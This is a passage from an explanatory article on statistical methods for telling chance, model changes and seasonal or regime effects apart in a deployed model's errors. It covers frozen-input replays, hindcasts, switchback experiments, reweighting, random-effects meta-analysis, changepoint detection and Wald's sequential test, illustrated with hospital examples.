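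A later comparison of the same two models, *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026), used 61 forecasts from each of four months. These 244 forecasts held as much information as 90 to 215 independent ones, depending on the forecast range. In July, GraphCast had the larger average error at five days, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.16), and even a significant difference would have described only that July.

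The number of years still limits comparisons of seasonal forecasts. In *Detecting improvements in forecast correlation skill*, Siegert, Bellprat and colleagues (2017) showed that a widely used test wrongly treats competing forecast systems as independent. Their replacement accounts for the correlation between the systems and has more power, but they still suggest about 40 years of hindcasts.

### Replaying a frozen set of inputs

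If the hospital suspects that the model itself has changed, it can test it on fixed inputs. When staff install the model, they save the records of several hundred patients and the model's predictions for them. Each week they run the model on the same records and compare the new predictions with the saved ones. Because the records never change, a mild influenza strain or a different case mix can't affect the result.

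In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) applied this design with the one-letter prompt "x". They sent it to a language model and requested one token (a word or part of a word), along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests, partly because a provider processes several customers' requests together and spreads them over different machines. The researchers therefore collected several responses on each of two occasions, averaged each token's log probability, and measured how much the averages had changed. They then shuffled the responses between the two occasions many times and calculated the p-value as the share of shuffles that produced a larger change.

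In tests on open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for over four months and identified 37 likely changes. The method works only where providers return log probabilities, and 23% of reachable endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter did so.

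A clear change in a frozen replay rules out chance and the season's patients as causes of that change. It does not show whether the new behaviour is worse or how long it will last, since a provider may switch configurations for only an afternoon. If the replay shows no change, all four readings remain possible, because an unchanged model can have a persistent bias or fail every winter.

The frozen set can also miss changes. If the hospital saved its records in July, they contain few influenza patients, and an update that affects only feverish patients may go unnoticed. Over the years, new tests and recording habits make the saved patients less like current ones. Replacing the set would break the comparison, so the hospital should keep the old set and add a second one. If staff save finished model inputs, replaying them bypasses the software that assembles them, so a fault in that software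 stays hidden.

### Replaying archived cases from earlier regimes

Running the current model on old cases with known outcomes, as forecasters do with hindcasts, tests it in several regimes at once. The hospital restores each patient's record as it stood at the time of prediction, runs the model, and averages the errors for each season. A pattern that recurs clearly across enough seasons rules out chance and a one-off effect, and shows whether the bias is persistent or conditional. If the model is accurate for all the past winters, a long-standing flaw is unlikely, although the model's inputs may have changed since.

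Of the four designs, only this one can separate persistent from conditional bias without waiting for new seasons. It needs an archive that preserves the original inputs, including values that staff later corrected. It also needs cases that the model was not trained on.

Few cases remain outside the training data of AI weather models. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) ran three models from 772 winter start dates between 1979 and 2025. Of these, 648 fell within the period on which all three models had trained, and only 58 fell after 2021. *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction* (2026) had 38 years of forecasts that overlapped the training data and 2.5 years that did not. *Can we create a \`race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) points out that moving to a new region does not help if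 the model trained on global data, and counts only the years after training, or real-time forecasts, as fully independent tests.

The shortage is worst for events that happen once a year. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026), which evaluates forecasts of the Indian monsoon's arrival, had six recent years outside most models' training data. It reached 20 years by adding 1965–1978, which came before the training data began. But those years predate the satellite record, so their forecasts start from poorer data, and a larger error might come from that data rather than from the models.

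If the triage model was trained on the hospital's archived winters, its errors on them will probably be too small, making the current winter look exceptional. The hospital could then mistake a persistent bias for a one-off effect. To avoid this, it could leave out each archived winter in turn, retrain a copy of the model on the rest, and test that copy on the omitted winter. However, this would test the training procedure, not the deployed model.

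Researchers who test financial forecasts on past data have tried to measure the distortion. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) introduced a way to weaken language models' memories of how share prices had moved, which cut the average return on dates within the training period by 67.1% in the most affected of five models. But *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) compared versions of return-forecasting models trained up to different years and found that later training data generally made forecasts of earlier returns less accurate. Because overlap can raise or lower measured performance, the hospital cannot correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

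Selecting cases with hindsight causes another distortion. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that questions written from later news reports favour events that happened, since newspapers rarely report that nothing happened. A hospital archive that keeps only patients with complete outcomes similarly omits those who transferred elsewhere.

The reference data can also share the model's flaws. *UT-GraphCast Hindcast Dataset* (2025) compares 45 years of GraphCast forecasts with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that GraphCast was trained on. Average temperature, rainfall and wind in the two datasets agree to within a few percent. If ERA5 has a bias in some region, GraphCast has probably learned it, and this comparison would not reveal it.

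### Alternating versions at random

Running two models on the same patients takes little extra work, but it doesn't reveal what would have happened if staff had acted on the other model's warnings. To find that out, the hospital has to put each version into use. A single rollback to the old version is not enough. If staff reinstall it at the end of January and needless alerts fall, the drop may have come from the end of the influenza wave.

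Random alternation, or a switchback experiment, spreads both versions over the same winter. The hospital could divide 20 weeks into weekly blocks and toss a coin to choose the version for each. It would discard the first day or two of every week, when the previous version may still influence care, and compare the average number of needless alerts under each version. To get a p-value, an analyst repeats the coin tosses thousands of times on a computer, keeping the recorded alerts fixed, and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. Seasons and autocorrelation do not invalidate this test, because it relies only on the known probabilities of the coin tosses.

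The number of random assignments limits the evidence. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that tests two fares on 20,000 requests, picking a fare at random for each block of 1,000. The company has only 20 independent assignments. The current fare may also affect later requests, for instance by changing where drivers are, an effect called carryover. Liu and Zhong's test allows for carryover by joining neighbouring blocks into sections, keeping the sections that had one fare throughout, and dropping the first requests in each.

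Joining blocks makes it harder for a small experiment to detect an effect. If 20 blocks are joined in pairs, about five of the ten resulting sections will have the same fare throughout. Five sections allow 32 possible assignments, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, and the experiment could not reach the 5% level however large the effect. If carryover fades well within a block, the company can keep all 20 blocks separate, which allows over a million assignments. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which frequent switching balances the versions over time while longer blocks let earlier effects fade.

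Hospital staff can also carry effects from one period into the next. After a week of false warnings, nurses may ignore the next week's alerts, whichever version produced them. They may also postpone decisions if they know the other version returns on Monday. Liu and Zhong provide tests for both problems, but a non-significant result does not show that carryover is absent. They also warn against using the same data both to choose how much to discard and to compare the versions.

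A significant difference between versions rules out chance and the winter's shared effects as explanations. If the new version produced needless alerts that the old one did not, the change between versions caused them. But the experiment covered only one winter, so the difference may be a conditional bias that disappears in summer, or an interaction specific to that year. The experiment also exposes some patients to the worse version, so it can't be used when either version is unsafe.

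### Reweighting to a fixed case mix

A hospital without a second model can still ask whether this winter's patients were simply harder to predict. It sorts patients into groups, finds the average error in each, and recalculates the overall average as if the mix had stayed the same. Suppose the triage record looks like this, with errors in percentage points:

| | With fever | Without fever | Overall error |
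|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier trials | 20% of patients, error +4 | 80% of patients, error −1 | 0 |
| This winter | 50% of patients, error +8 | 50% of patients, error 0 | +4 |

With the trials' mix, this winter's error would be 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.6 points. The changed mix therefore seems to account for 2.4 of the 4 points.

If reweighting removes most of a deviation, the model probably has a flaw that depends on the kind of patient. The hospital can test for this conditional bias by checking feverish patients in summer, without waiting for another winter. If the deviation remains, the recorded patient mix did not cause it. The cause could still be a persistent bias, an unrecorded feature of this winter, or chance.

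Reweighting needs no experiment, but it makes the estimate less precise. Giving the patients without fever four times the weight of the others reduces the effective sample size from 200 to 147. With 100 patients in each group, the standard error of each group's average is nearly three points, so the difference between +4 and +8 could easily be chance. Reweighting also fails when the records omit an important characteristic, such as the strain of influenza, or when one period has patients unlike any in the other.

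### Dividing a change between inputs and outcomes

The 1.6 points that reweighting left in the triage example reflect a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, since feverish patients with the same scores needed intensive care less often than before. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write the division as

$$E_1[\ell] - E_0[\ell] = \big(E_1[Z_0] - E_0[Z_0]\big) + E_1[Z_1 - Z_0]$$

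Here $\ell$ is the error, $E_0$ and $E_1$ are averages over the old and new patients, and $Z_0$ and $Z_1$ are the expected errors for a given kind of patient in each period. The first term changes the mix while keeping the old errors, and the second changes the errors while keeping the new mix. In the example, this assigns 1.5 points to the mix and 2.5 to the relation, whereas reweighting to the trials' mix assigned 2.4 to the mix and 1.6 to the relation. Both calculations are correct. They differ because fevers became more common while the errors on them grew, and the order of the steps determines whether the combined effect of those two changes is counted under the mix or the relation.

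*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) compares the errors on a third mix, which emphasises the kinds of cases common in both periods. If the old and new cases have densities $p$ and $q$, the third mix has a density proportional to $pq/(p+q)$. In the triage example, 32% of patients in the third mix are feverish, and the comparison attributes 2.05 points to the change in mix and 1.95 to the change in the relation. When cases have many features, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict which period each case came from, and give most weight to the cases it cannot place confidently.

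The method was tested on a model that predicted employment with 70% accuracy in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. People's education, which differs between the states, was deliberately withheld from the model. The method attributed much of the drop in accuracy to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. Retraining the model on West Virginia alone, with education included, raised its accuracy in Maryland to 70%. An apparent change in the relation may therefore come from a missing input, and does not prove that outcomes arise differently in the new place.

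Singh and colleagues extended the approach to subgroups. They moved a model that predicts hospital readmission from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients, and its accuracy fell by 6.1%. In one subgroup, which made up 41.8% of the new patients, it fell by 15.4%. The number of earlier emergency visits was the leading explanation for both the changed mix and the changed relation, which suggested that the hospitals defined it differently. The researchers found that the hospitals extracted it from their records in different ways. After they corrected this, the changed mix no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup.

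That analysis used about 7,000 patients from each hospital. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each setting, the method detected a changed relation in a subgroup only 56% of the time. Small samples also weaken the method's second stage, which lists a variable as a possible explanation when a test fails to reject it. With 200 patients, the test would reject very few variables, so nearly all of them could be listed.

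*ShapShift* (2026) attributes changes in a model's predictions to subgroups. A hospital could run such an analysis before it knows the outcomes. The analysis can locate a change, but it cannot show that the predictions have become less accurate.

To handle a recording fault that coincides with a new case mix, Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both on old cases with known outcomes. For example, if an analyst learns from logs that a database failed to match half of current customers with their activity, the analyst blanks the same fields for a random half of the old customers, fills the gaps as the live system does, and runs the model. The analyst then reweights the old customers to match the current mix, using only fields that the fault left intact. Repeating the calculation without the fault lets the analyst estimate how much accuracy a repair would recover. The analyst can reproduce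 only faults that appear in the logs.

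## How can results from several regimes be combined?

Most of these comparisons produce one figure per regime, such as a winter's average error or the average difference between two models. Suppose a second hospital uses the length-of-stay model and checks 45 patients in each of four winters. On average, the forecasts are 1.9, 0.4 and 1.3 days too long in the first three winters and 0.2 days too short in the fourth. If errors within a winter have a standard deviation of 3 days, each average has a standard error of $3/\sqrt{45}$, or about 0.45 days.

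The simplest way to combine the figures is to assume that the model has the same true error every winter. The estimate is then the plain average, 0.85 days, with a standard error of $0.45/\sqrt{4}$, or 0.23 days, so it is nearly four standard errors from zero. But the spread of the four winter averages is evidence against this assumption, because if the true error never changed, case noise would scatter them this widely only about once in 200 times.

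### A model with two levels

Much of the theory for such cases comes from meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies. With winters in place of studies, the usual model is

$$y_r \sim N(\theta_r,\, s^2), \qquad \theta_r \sim N(b,\, \tau^2)$$

where $N$ is a normal distribution with the given mean and variance. The observed average error in winter $r$ is $y_r$, and $s$ is its standard error. The winter's true error, $\theta_r$, is the average that the hospital would find with unlimited patients, or $b + u_r$ in the earlier notation. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model because the observed figures vary around the true errors, which in turn vary around $b$.

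The variance of the four figures, 0.87, gives an estimate of τ. Case noise should contribute $s^2$, or 0.20, of that variance. The remaining 0.67 is the estimate of τ², so τ is about 0.8 days. The standard error of the average becomes $\sqrt{0.87/4}$, or 0.47 days, twice the earlier figure. With the critical value of 3.18 for four data points, the 95% interval for $b$ runs from −0.6 to 2.3 days. This interval includes zero, so the hospital can no longer conclude that the model has a lasting bias.

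The hierarchical model assumes that the winters are exchangeable. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, describe exchangeability as a judgement, made before seeing the results, that the true effects may differ but nobody can tell which will be larger. Two winters and two summers would not be exchangeable if influenza affects the hospital's model, nor would four winters during which that model was going out of date. The hospital's figures fall by about half a day per winter. Extending that trend gives an error of −0.5 days next winter, whereas the hierarchical model predicts +0.85. Four points are too few to tell which prediction is better. When the hospital knows of a difference in advance, it can include that difference in the hierarchical model and treat only the remaining variation as exchangeable.

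### Partial pooling

The hospital may also want to know how wrong the model was in one particular winter. It could use that winter's figure alone, which ignores the other three, or the overall average, which ignores the differences. The hierarchical model leads to a compromise called partial pooling:

$$\hat\theta_r = \lambda \bar{y} + (1-\lambda)\, y_r, \qquad \lambda = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\tau^2}$$

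The weight λ determines how far each winter's estimate moves towards the overall average, which is called shrinkage. Here λ is 0.23, so the first winter's estimate falls from 1.9 days to 1.66 and the last winter's rises from −0.2 to 0.04. If the hospital had checked only five patients in the first winter, λ for that winter would have been 0.73, and with the same overall average its estimate would have fallen to about 1.1 days. Shrinkage allows for the fact that an extreme figure from a small sample is probably partly due to luck.

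Everything depends on τ, however:

| Assumed τ (days) | Weight on the overall average | Estimate for the first winter | Standard error of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 69% | 1.17 | 0.27 |
| 0.82 | 23% | 1.66 | 0.47 |
| 3.4 | 2% | 1.88 | 1.71 |

At τ = 0 the model is back to one common error, and at a very large τ each winter stands almost alone.

### The average winter and the next winter

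The interval from −0.6 to 2.3 days is for $b$, the average error over many winters of this kind, and it would shrink towards a single value as winters accumulated. A manager planning beds for next winter needs a prediction interval, the range in which that winter's true error will probably fall. More data cannot shrink this range below the real variation between winters. Even if the hospital knew that $b$ was 0.85 and τ was 0.82, the forecasts would be too short on average in about 15% of winters.

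For $R$ regimes, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter proposed the interval

$$\bar{y} \pm t_{R-2}\sqrt{\text{SE}(\bar{y})^2 + \hat\tau^2}$$

where $t_{R-2}$ is the critical value of a t distribution with $R-2$ degrees of freedom. For four winters that value is 4.30, and the interval runs from −3.2 to 4.9 days. It is much wider than the spread of the observed figures, mainly because the critical value has to make up for a very uncertain τ. In their own example, 14 studies compared how easily people with and without eating disorders switch between tasks. The 95% interval for the average difference was 0.19 to 0.53 standard deviations, clearly above zero, while the prediction interval for a new study was −0.01 to 0.74.

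*When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes the use of the t distribution here as an ad hoc modification. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026) replaces the t distribution with a simulation. Each run draws a value of τ compatible with the observed scatter, then a value of $b$ compatible with that τ, then a value for a new winter. After thousands of runs, the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the new-winter values. For the hospital's data, this gives about −2.4 to 4.1 days. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025) also allows for uncertainty in τ. It reports that its intervals typically reach 95% coverage with more than three studies, while versions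 that ignore this uncertainty typically do not.

Even then, a 95% prediction interval covers 95% of the true effects only on average over many analyses. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated thousands of meta-analyses and measured how much of the distribution of true effects each interval covered. With five studies that differed substantially, 60% of the intervals from a method with the correct average coverage contained over 99% of the true effects. A few intervals that contained only 20% to 60% brought the average down to 95%. A hospital with four or five winters of data therefore probably has an interval that is too wide, but it may have one that is far too narrow, and it can't tell from its data which it has.

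### Estimating τ from three to five regimes

Four winters give three independent comparisons for estimating τ. Noma and Schwarzer use the exact distribution of Cochran's $Q$, a standard measure of scatter, to find which values of τ fit the data. The hospital's 95% interval for τ is 0.28 to 3.4 days. At the lower end, winters hardly differ, while at the upper end the error could reach six days in either direction in an ordinary winter.

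The estimate of τ can also be exactly zero. When the winters differ less than expected from case noise alone, subtracting $s^2$ from the observed variance gives a negative number, and τ is usually set to zero. If the true τ were 0.45 days, this would happen in about a third of four-winter samples. The analyst would then again be assuming one common error, with a standard error that is too small.

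Small-sample corrections widen the interval for $b$ to allow for this. The DerSimonian–Laird method multiplies the standard error by 1.96 as though τ were known, which gives −0.1 to 1.8 days for the hospital. IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014) report in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward* that this often gives the wrong false-alarm rate. They favour the Hartung–Knapp correction, which uses a t distribution and a standard error based on the observed scatter. With equal standard errors, it matches the t-test on winter averages and gives −0.6 to 2.3 days.

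That correction can make the interval too narrow when regimes agree by chance. If the four averages had been 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 days, the interval would have run from 0.76 to 0.94 days, although each average has a standard error of 0.45. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, examine a more conservative version that does not let the standard error fall below the value calculated by assuming that all regimes share the same error. Here it gives an interval from 0.1 to 1.6 days. Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017), in *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, recommend reporting the conventional results alongside the corrected ones as a check.

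Bayesian methods add outside information in the form of a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values of τ are plausible before the data arrive. The choice matters a great deal with four winters. A half-normal prior is the right-hand half of a bell curve that peaks at zero, and its scale sets how large τ is likely to be. With a flat prior for $b$, the hospital's data give these results:

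| Prior for τ | What it assumes | 95% interval for $b$ (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | τ is below 1 day with 95% probability | 0.04 to 1.66 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | τ is below 2 days with 95% probability | −0.25 to 1.95 |
| Uniform | all values of τ are equally plausible | −1.5 to 3.2 |

An analyst with the narrowest prior would report a lasting bias, and one with either of the others would not.

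In *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020), Röver, Bender and colleagues study examples with two to five studies and warn that with so few, the result may largely reflect the prior. They consider the uniform prior overly conservative for so few studies, and it does not work at all with two. They also advise against the inverse-gamma prior, once a common default, because results are sensitive to its exact settings. In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (2006), Gelman had recommended the half-t family for small numbers of groups. This family has a heavier tail than the half-normal. By 2018, in *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, Gelman preferred a half-normal prior.

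The hospital should therefore base its prior on information from outside these four winters, such as the variation between winters at other hospitals. It should choose the prior before seeing the results and also report the results under a wider prior. Röver and colleagues point out that overestimating τ is often less harmful than underestimating it, because a larger τ moves the analysis towards treating each regime separately.

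### Overdispersion on a funnel plot

Health regulators faced the same problem when they compared hospitals. A funnel plot shows each hospital's rate, such as the share of patients readmitted within 30 days, against its number of patients. Control limits around the national average narrow as the number of patients grows. If hospitals differed only by chance, about 998 in 1,000 would fall within the 99.8% limits. When the statistician David Spiegelhalter plotted English readmission rates, most hospitals fell outside these limits. He attributed this excess variation, called overdispersion, to many small differences between hospitals that the risk adjustment had missed and that need not indicate poor care.

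One remedy multiplies every hospital's variance by the same factor. Another adds τ² to each hospital's variance s², giving limits of $\pm 1.96\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}$ around the target. Spiegelhalter preferred adding τ² because it fits the belief that hospitals have different true rates. England's health regulator adopted this method for its ratings. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (2011) describes a system that monitored more than 200,000 indicators for excess deaths, using scores adjusted in this way where necessary.

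The two remedies differ most in large samples. Suppose we estimate from other hospitals' records that τ is 1 day for the length-of-stay model. For a winter with 45 patients, either remedy gives 95% limits of about ±2.1 days around zero, so the first winter's 1.9 days falls within them. Without an allowance for τ, it would lie 4.2 standard errors from zero. For a winter with 4,500 patients, multiplying by the same factor gives limits of ±0.2 days, and the hospital would raise an alert almost every winter. The added term keeps the limits at about ±2.0 days, because differences between winters do not shrink as the number of patients grows.

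Allowing for overdispersion can also hide the fault the hospital is looking for. If one bad winter is among those used to estimate τ, it widens the limits enough to fall inside them. Spiegelhalter guarded against this by pulling in the most extreme values before estimating τ, but with only four winters this leaves little to estimate it from. Like a control chart, the plot may also never flag a model that is off by one day every year.

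Comparing each unit with itself can remove overdispersion entirely. Spiegelhalter found that teenage pregnancy rates varied far more between English health authorities than would be expected by chance, but the changes in those rates between 1998 and 2001 varied no more than expected. Stable local influences had cancelled out, as shared effects do in a paired comparison.

### When nobody knows where the regimes begin

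The hospital can use a calendar to date the start of winter, but not a supplier's unannounced change to a data feed. Changepoint methods estimate the date of such a change from the model's errors. For every possible date, the analyst compares the average error before and after it, then takes the date with the largest standardised difference as the estimated changepoint.

Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, warns that a critical value meant for one date chosen beforehand may be too lenient for the largest difference found by searching many dates. Twelve monthly averages allow 11 possible dates, and 11 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 43% of the time. The tests use the same data, so the actual rate is lower but still far above 5%. The analyst can correct for this by shuffling the months many times, repeating the entire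 search on each shuffled series, and counting how often the largest difference matches or exceeds the observed one.

Shuffling assumes that the order of the months doesn't matter when nothing has changed. Autocorrelation breaks that assumption, and Song notes that alternatives, such as shuffling whole blocks of time, bring their own assumptions. In *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection*, Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues (2026) monitor data as they arrive. They explain that when data are correlated in time, methods that assume independence give more false positives or take longer to detect a change. Their method first subtracts from each value the part that earlier values predict. If the correlation between successive days is 0.6 and the average rises by one day and stays there, the first adjusted value rises by one day but later ones are only 0.4 days above their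 original level, so evidence for a real shift builds up slowly.

Fan and colleagues estimate the correlation from a trial period in which nothing changes. If the hospital's trial period falls within one summer, it contains no variation between seasons, so the start of winter will look like a changepoint.

A search that allows only one change can also miss temporary deviations. Song points out that a rise followed by a fall can cancel out when the comparison covers a long interval. Over-warning that starts in December and ends in February follows this pattern. Searching many shorter intervals can reveal it, but this requires more tests, each with less data.

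### Regime switching and long memory

Regime-switching models assume that the process moves back and forth between a few states. In the simplest version, the average error is $\mu_0$ in one state and $\mu_1$ in the other, and each day the process stays in its current state with a fixed probability. A staying probability of 0.99 means that a state lasts 100 days on average. Fitting the model produces estimates of both averages, the staying probabilities and the chance that each day belonged to each state. These models suit conditional bias, in which the same error returns. However, the number of times the process has entered each state limits the evidence, just as the number of winters limits the evidence for a winter bias, so a year of daily errors with one long bad spell provides only one example of a bad spell.

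Slow drift can look much the same. A series has long memory if its correlations fade so slowly that distant observations still carry information about each other. The variance of the sum of $T$ observations then grows like $T^{2d+1}$, with $d > 0$, instead of in proportion to $T$, so the standard error of the average shrinks like $T^{d-1/2}$. With $d = 0.3$, halving the standard error takes 32 times as many observations, compared with four times as many when $d = 0$.

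Diebold and Inoue (1999), in *Long Memory and Structural Change*, proved that regime switching is easily confused with long memory if switches are rare relative to the length of the series. For each of several settings, they also simulated 10,000 series that switched between two averages and had no true long memory, then applied a standard test whose false-alarm rate should have been 5%. With a 0.99 probability of staying in the current state at each step, the false-alarm rate was 38% for series of 100 observations and 98% for series of 1,000. With a probability of 0.95, it reached 49% at 400 observations and fell to 17% at 4,000, because the longer series contained enough switches for the test to distinguish them from long memory more often.

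The distinction matters to the hospital because a switching model predicts that a past error level will return, while long memory implies no fixed levels to return to. Diebold and Inoue caution against calling one description true and the other spurious. When only a few switches have occurred, they regard the two as different labels for the same phenomenon and think either may work for prediction. Under either description, an average over one long series is much less certain than its length suggests.

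### Labels drawn after seeing the errors

An analyst can also create a difference between regimes by defining them from the results. Suppose the hospital has 12 weekly averages that contain only independent noise. If the analyst sorts them into the six worst weeks and the six best, the two groups will differ by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. The usual formula for two groups of six gives a standard error of 0.58 standard deviations, so a difference produced entirely by the sorting looks like 2.6 standard errors.

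In practice, it can be hard to notice that periods have been sorted into regimes by the model's errors. For example, someone notices that the model did badly in late January, remembers that the hospital was short of nurses, and moves the start of the "staff shortage" back by a week to include one more bad day. Each step sounds reasonable, but the boundary now depends partly on the errors, so a test that compares the errors on either side of it is no longer fair.

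Fixing the labels in advance prevents this. The hospital can write a rule that uses only outside information. For example, an influenza period could begin when the regional laboratory reports more than a set number of positive tests and end when the count falls below that number. Calendar dates, software releases and equipment changes are also suitable boundaries. Staff who have not seen the errors can apply the same rule to old records.

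If the hospital has already explored the data, it needs new regimes for the test. Setting aside half of each week's patients is not enough, because both halves share that week's influences. The same weeks will look bad in both halves whether or not the label predicts anything.

A leave-one-regime-out check makes better use of a short record. The analyst removes one winter, repeats the whole analysis on the others, including any choice of boundaries, and tests the result on the omitted winter. Suppose the second hospital plans to subtract 0.85 days from its forecasts. This correction reduces the typical (root-mean-square) winter error from 1.17 to 0.81 days on the four winters used to estimate it. When the correction for each winter is estimated only from the other three, the typical error is 1.08 days, so about three-quarters of the apparent benefit disappears.

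### Testing whether an error returns

A conditional bias becomes testable when its regime recurs. The hospital extends the earlier equation with a term for the kind of regime:

$$\text{error}_{ri} = b + c\,x_r + u_r + e_{ri}$$

Here $x_r$ is 1 in winter and 0 in summer, $b$ is now the average error in summer, and $c$ is the extra error in winter. The regime effect $u_r$ covers whatever else is specific to a single season. The bias is conditional if $c$ is large and $b$ is near zero, and persistent if $b$ is large and $c$ is near zero.

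Suppose the average errors in the summers after each of the four winters were 0.1, −0.5, 0.3 and −0.3 days. Subtracting each summer's average from that of the winter before it gives differences of 1.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.1 days, and cancels any influence that lasted the whole year. The average difference is 0.95 days, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 2.1. The difference is positive in all four years, but the interval includes zero, so four years are not enough to establish that winter errors are higher than summer errors.

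If the hospital suspected a winter bias because of the first winter's large error, that year should not count as confirmation. Staff would not have looked into a small error, so the size of this one is partly a result of selection. The other three years give an average difference of 0.67 days, with an interval from −0.6 to 1.9.

A cruder test does not assume normal distributions. If winter makes no difference, each year's winter error is equally likely to be above or below its summer error. If the years are also independent, the chance that the winter error is higher in each of the next four years is about 6%, and for five years it is 1 in 32, or about 3%. A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore requires the pattern to recur at least five times after the year that raised the suspicion.

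It is also ambiguous when an error does not recur. If the error is absent in the fifth winter, the first winter's error may have been a one-off, or the error may depend on a particular influenza strain that did not circulate. The hospital can redefine the regime as winters with that strain, but it then has to start counting recurrences again, and those winters will come less often.

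## What happens when the data are tested again and again?

Hospital staff usually check a model's figures every week or month and raise an alarm as soon as a result looks significant. If a test has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm when used once, repeating it as the data accumulate raises the chance of at least one false alarm above 5%.

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the effect for a trial that compares two equally good treatments and tests all the data so far at regular intervals:

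| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm, testing at 5% each time | Level per test that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Five tests on separate data would produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. Here the figure is 14%, because each test reuses the earlier data and its result tends to match the previous one. The chance keeps growing with more tests, to 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. With endless testing a false alarm is certain, because the ratio of the average difference to its standard error eventually crosses any fixed threshold. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, reports simulated false-alarm rates more than twice the nominal level after 10,000 observations, even under a more cautious stopping rule.

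Repeated testing is common. In Pocock's survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 had analysed their results before the end, and most had no rule for stopping early. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

Pocock's remedy is to run every test at the stricter level in the last column. In one trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, with five planned tests, the last test gave a p-value below 0.05 but above the corrected level of 0.0158. Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

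This correction requires a fixed number of tests, but a deployed model usually has no planned end date. The hospital could instead divide the 5% among an unlimited number of tests, giving test number $i$ a share proportional to $1/i^2$. The first test would get 3% and the tenth 0.03%. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) compared such a scheme with a method based on betting, which gave tighter limits at every sample size they tried.

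### Wald's sequential test

Suppose the hospital uses a language model to draft discharge letters, and a reviewer flags any letter that contains a serious error. In trials, the reviewer flagged 2% of letters. The hospital wants to know if the rate has risen to 6%.

In the 1940s, Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test for choices like this. It keeps a running likelihood ratio, Λ, which starts at 1 and changes with each letter:

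$$\Lambda_t = \Lambda_{t-1} \times \frac{\text{probability of result } t \text{ if the rate is 6\%}}{\text{probability of result } t \text{ if the rate is 2\%}}$$

Each flagged letter multiplies Λ by 0.06/0.02, or 3, and each clean letter multiplies it by 0.94/0.98, or about 0.959. The test stops in favour of 6% when Λ reaches an upper threshold and in favour of 2% when it falls to a lower one. Wald set these at approximately $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ and $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, where α is the permitted chance of a false alarm and β that of missing a real rise. With α at 5% and β at 20%, the thresholds are 16 and 0.21. A run of 38 clean letters at the start would stop the test in favour of 2%.

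For independent cases, the sequential test needs the fewest cases on average, under either rate, of any test with error probabilities as low. Here it needs about 80 letters on average, while a test of fixed size with the same error limits needs about 130. However, Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that Wald's approximate thresholds guarantee only that the two error probabilities sum to at most α + β. Thresholds of 1/α and β, here 20 and 0.2, keep each error probability within its own limit.

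Wald's test stops once it reaches a decision, which suits a batch of goods better than a model in daily use. If the test accepts a rate of 2%, the rate could rise the following week, after testing has ended. The hospital can instead drop the lower threshold and keep testing until Λ reaches 20, however long that takes. Vaccine-safety monitors use a related test called MaxSPRT, as well as alpha spending, which divides the allowed probability of a false alarm among planned tests.

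### Evidence that remains valid whenever one stops

Suppose the reviewer flags five of the first 60 letters. The evidence is then

$$3^5 \times 0.959^{55} \approx 25$$

which passes the threshold of 20. The alarm would also have sounded if the third flag had come within the first 10 letters, the fourth within the first 37, or the fifth within the first 64.

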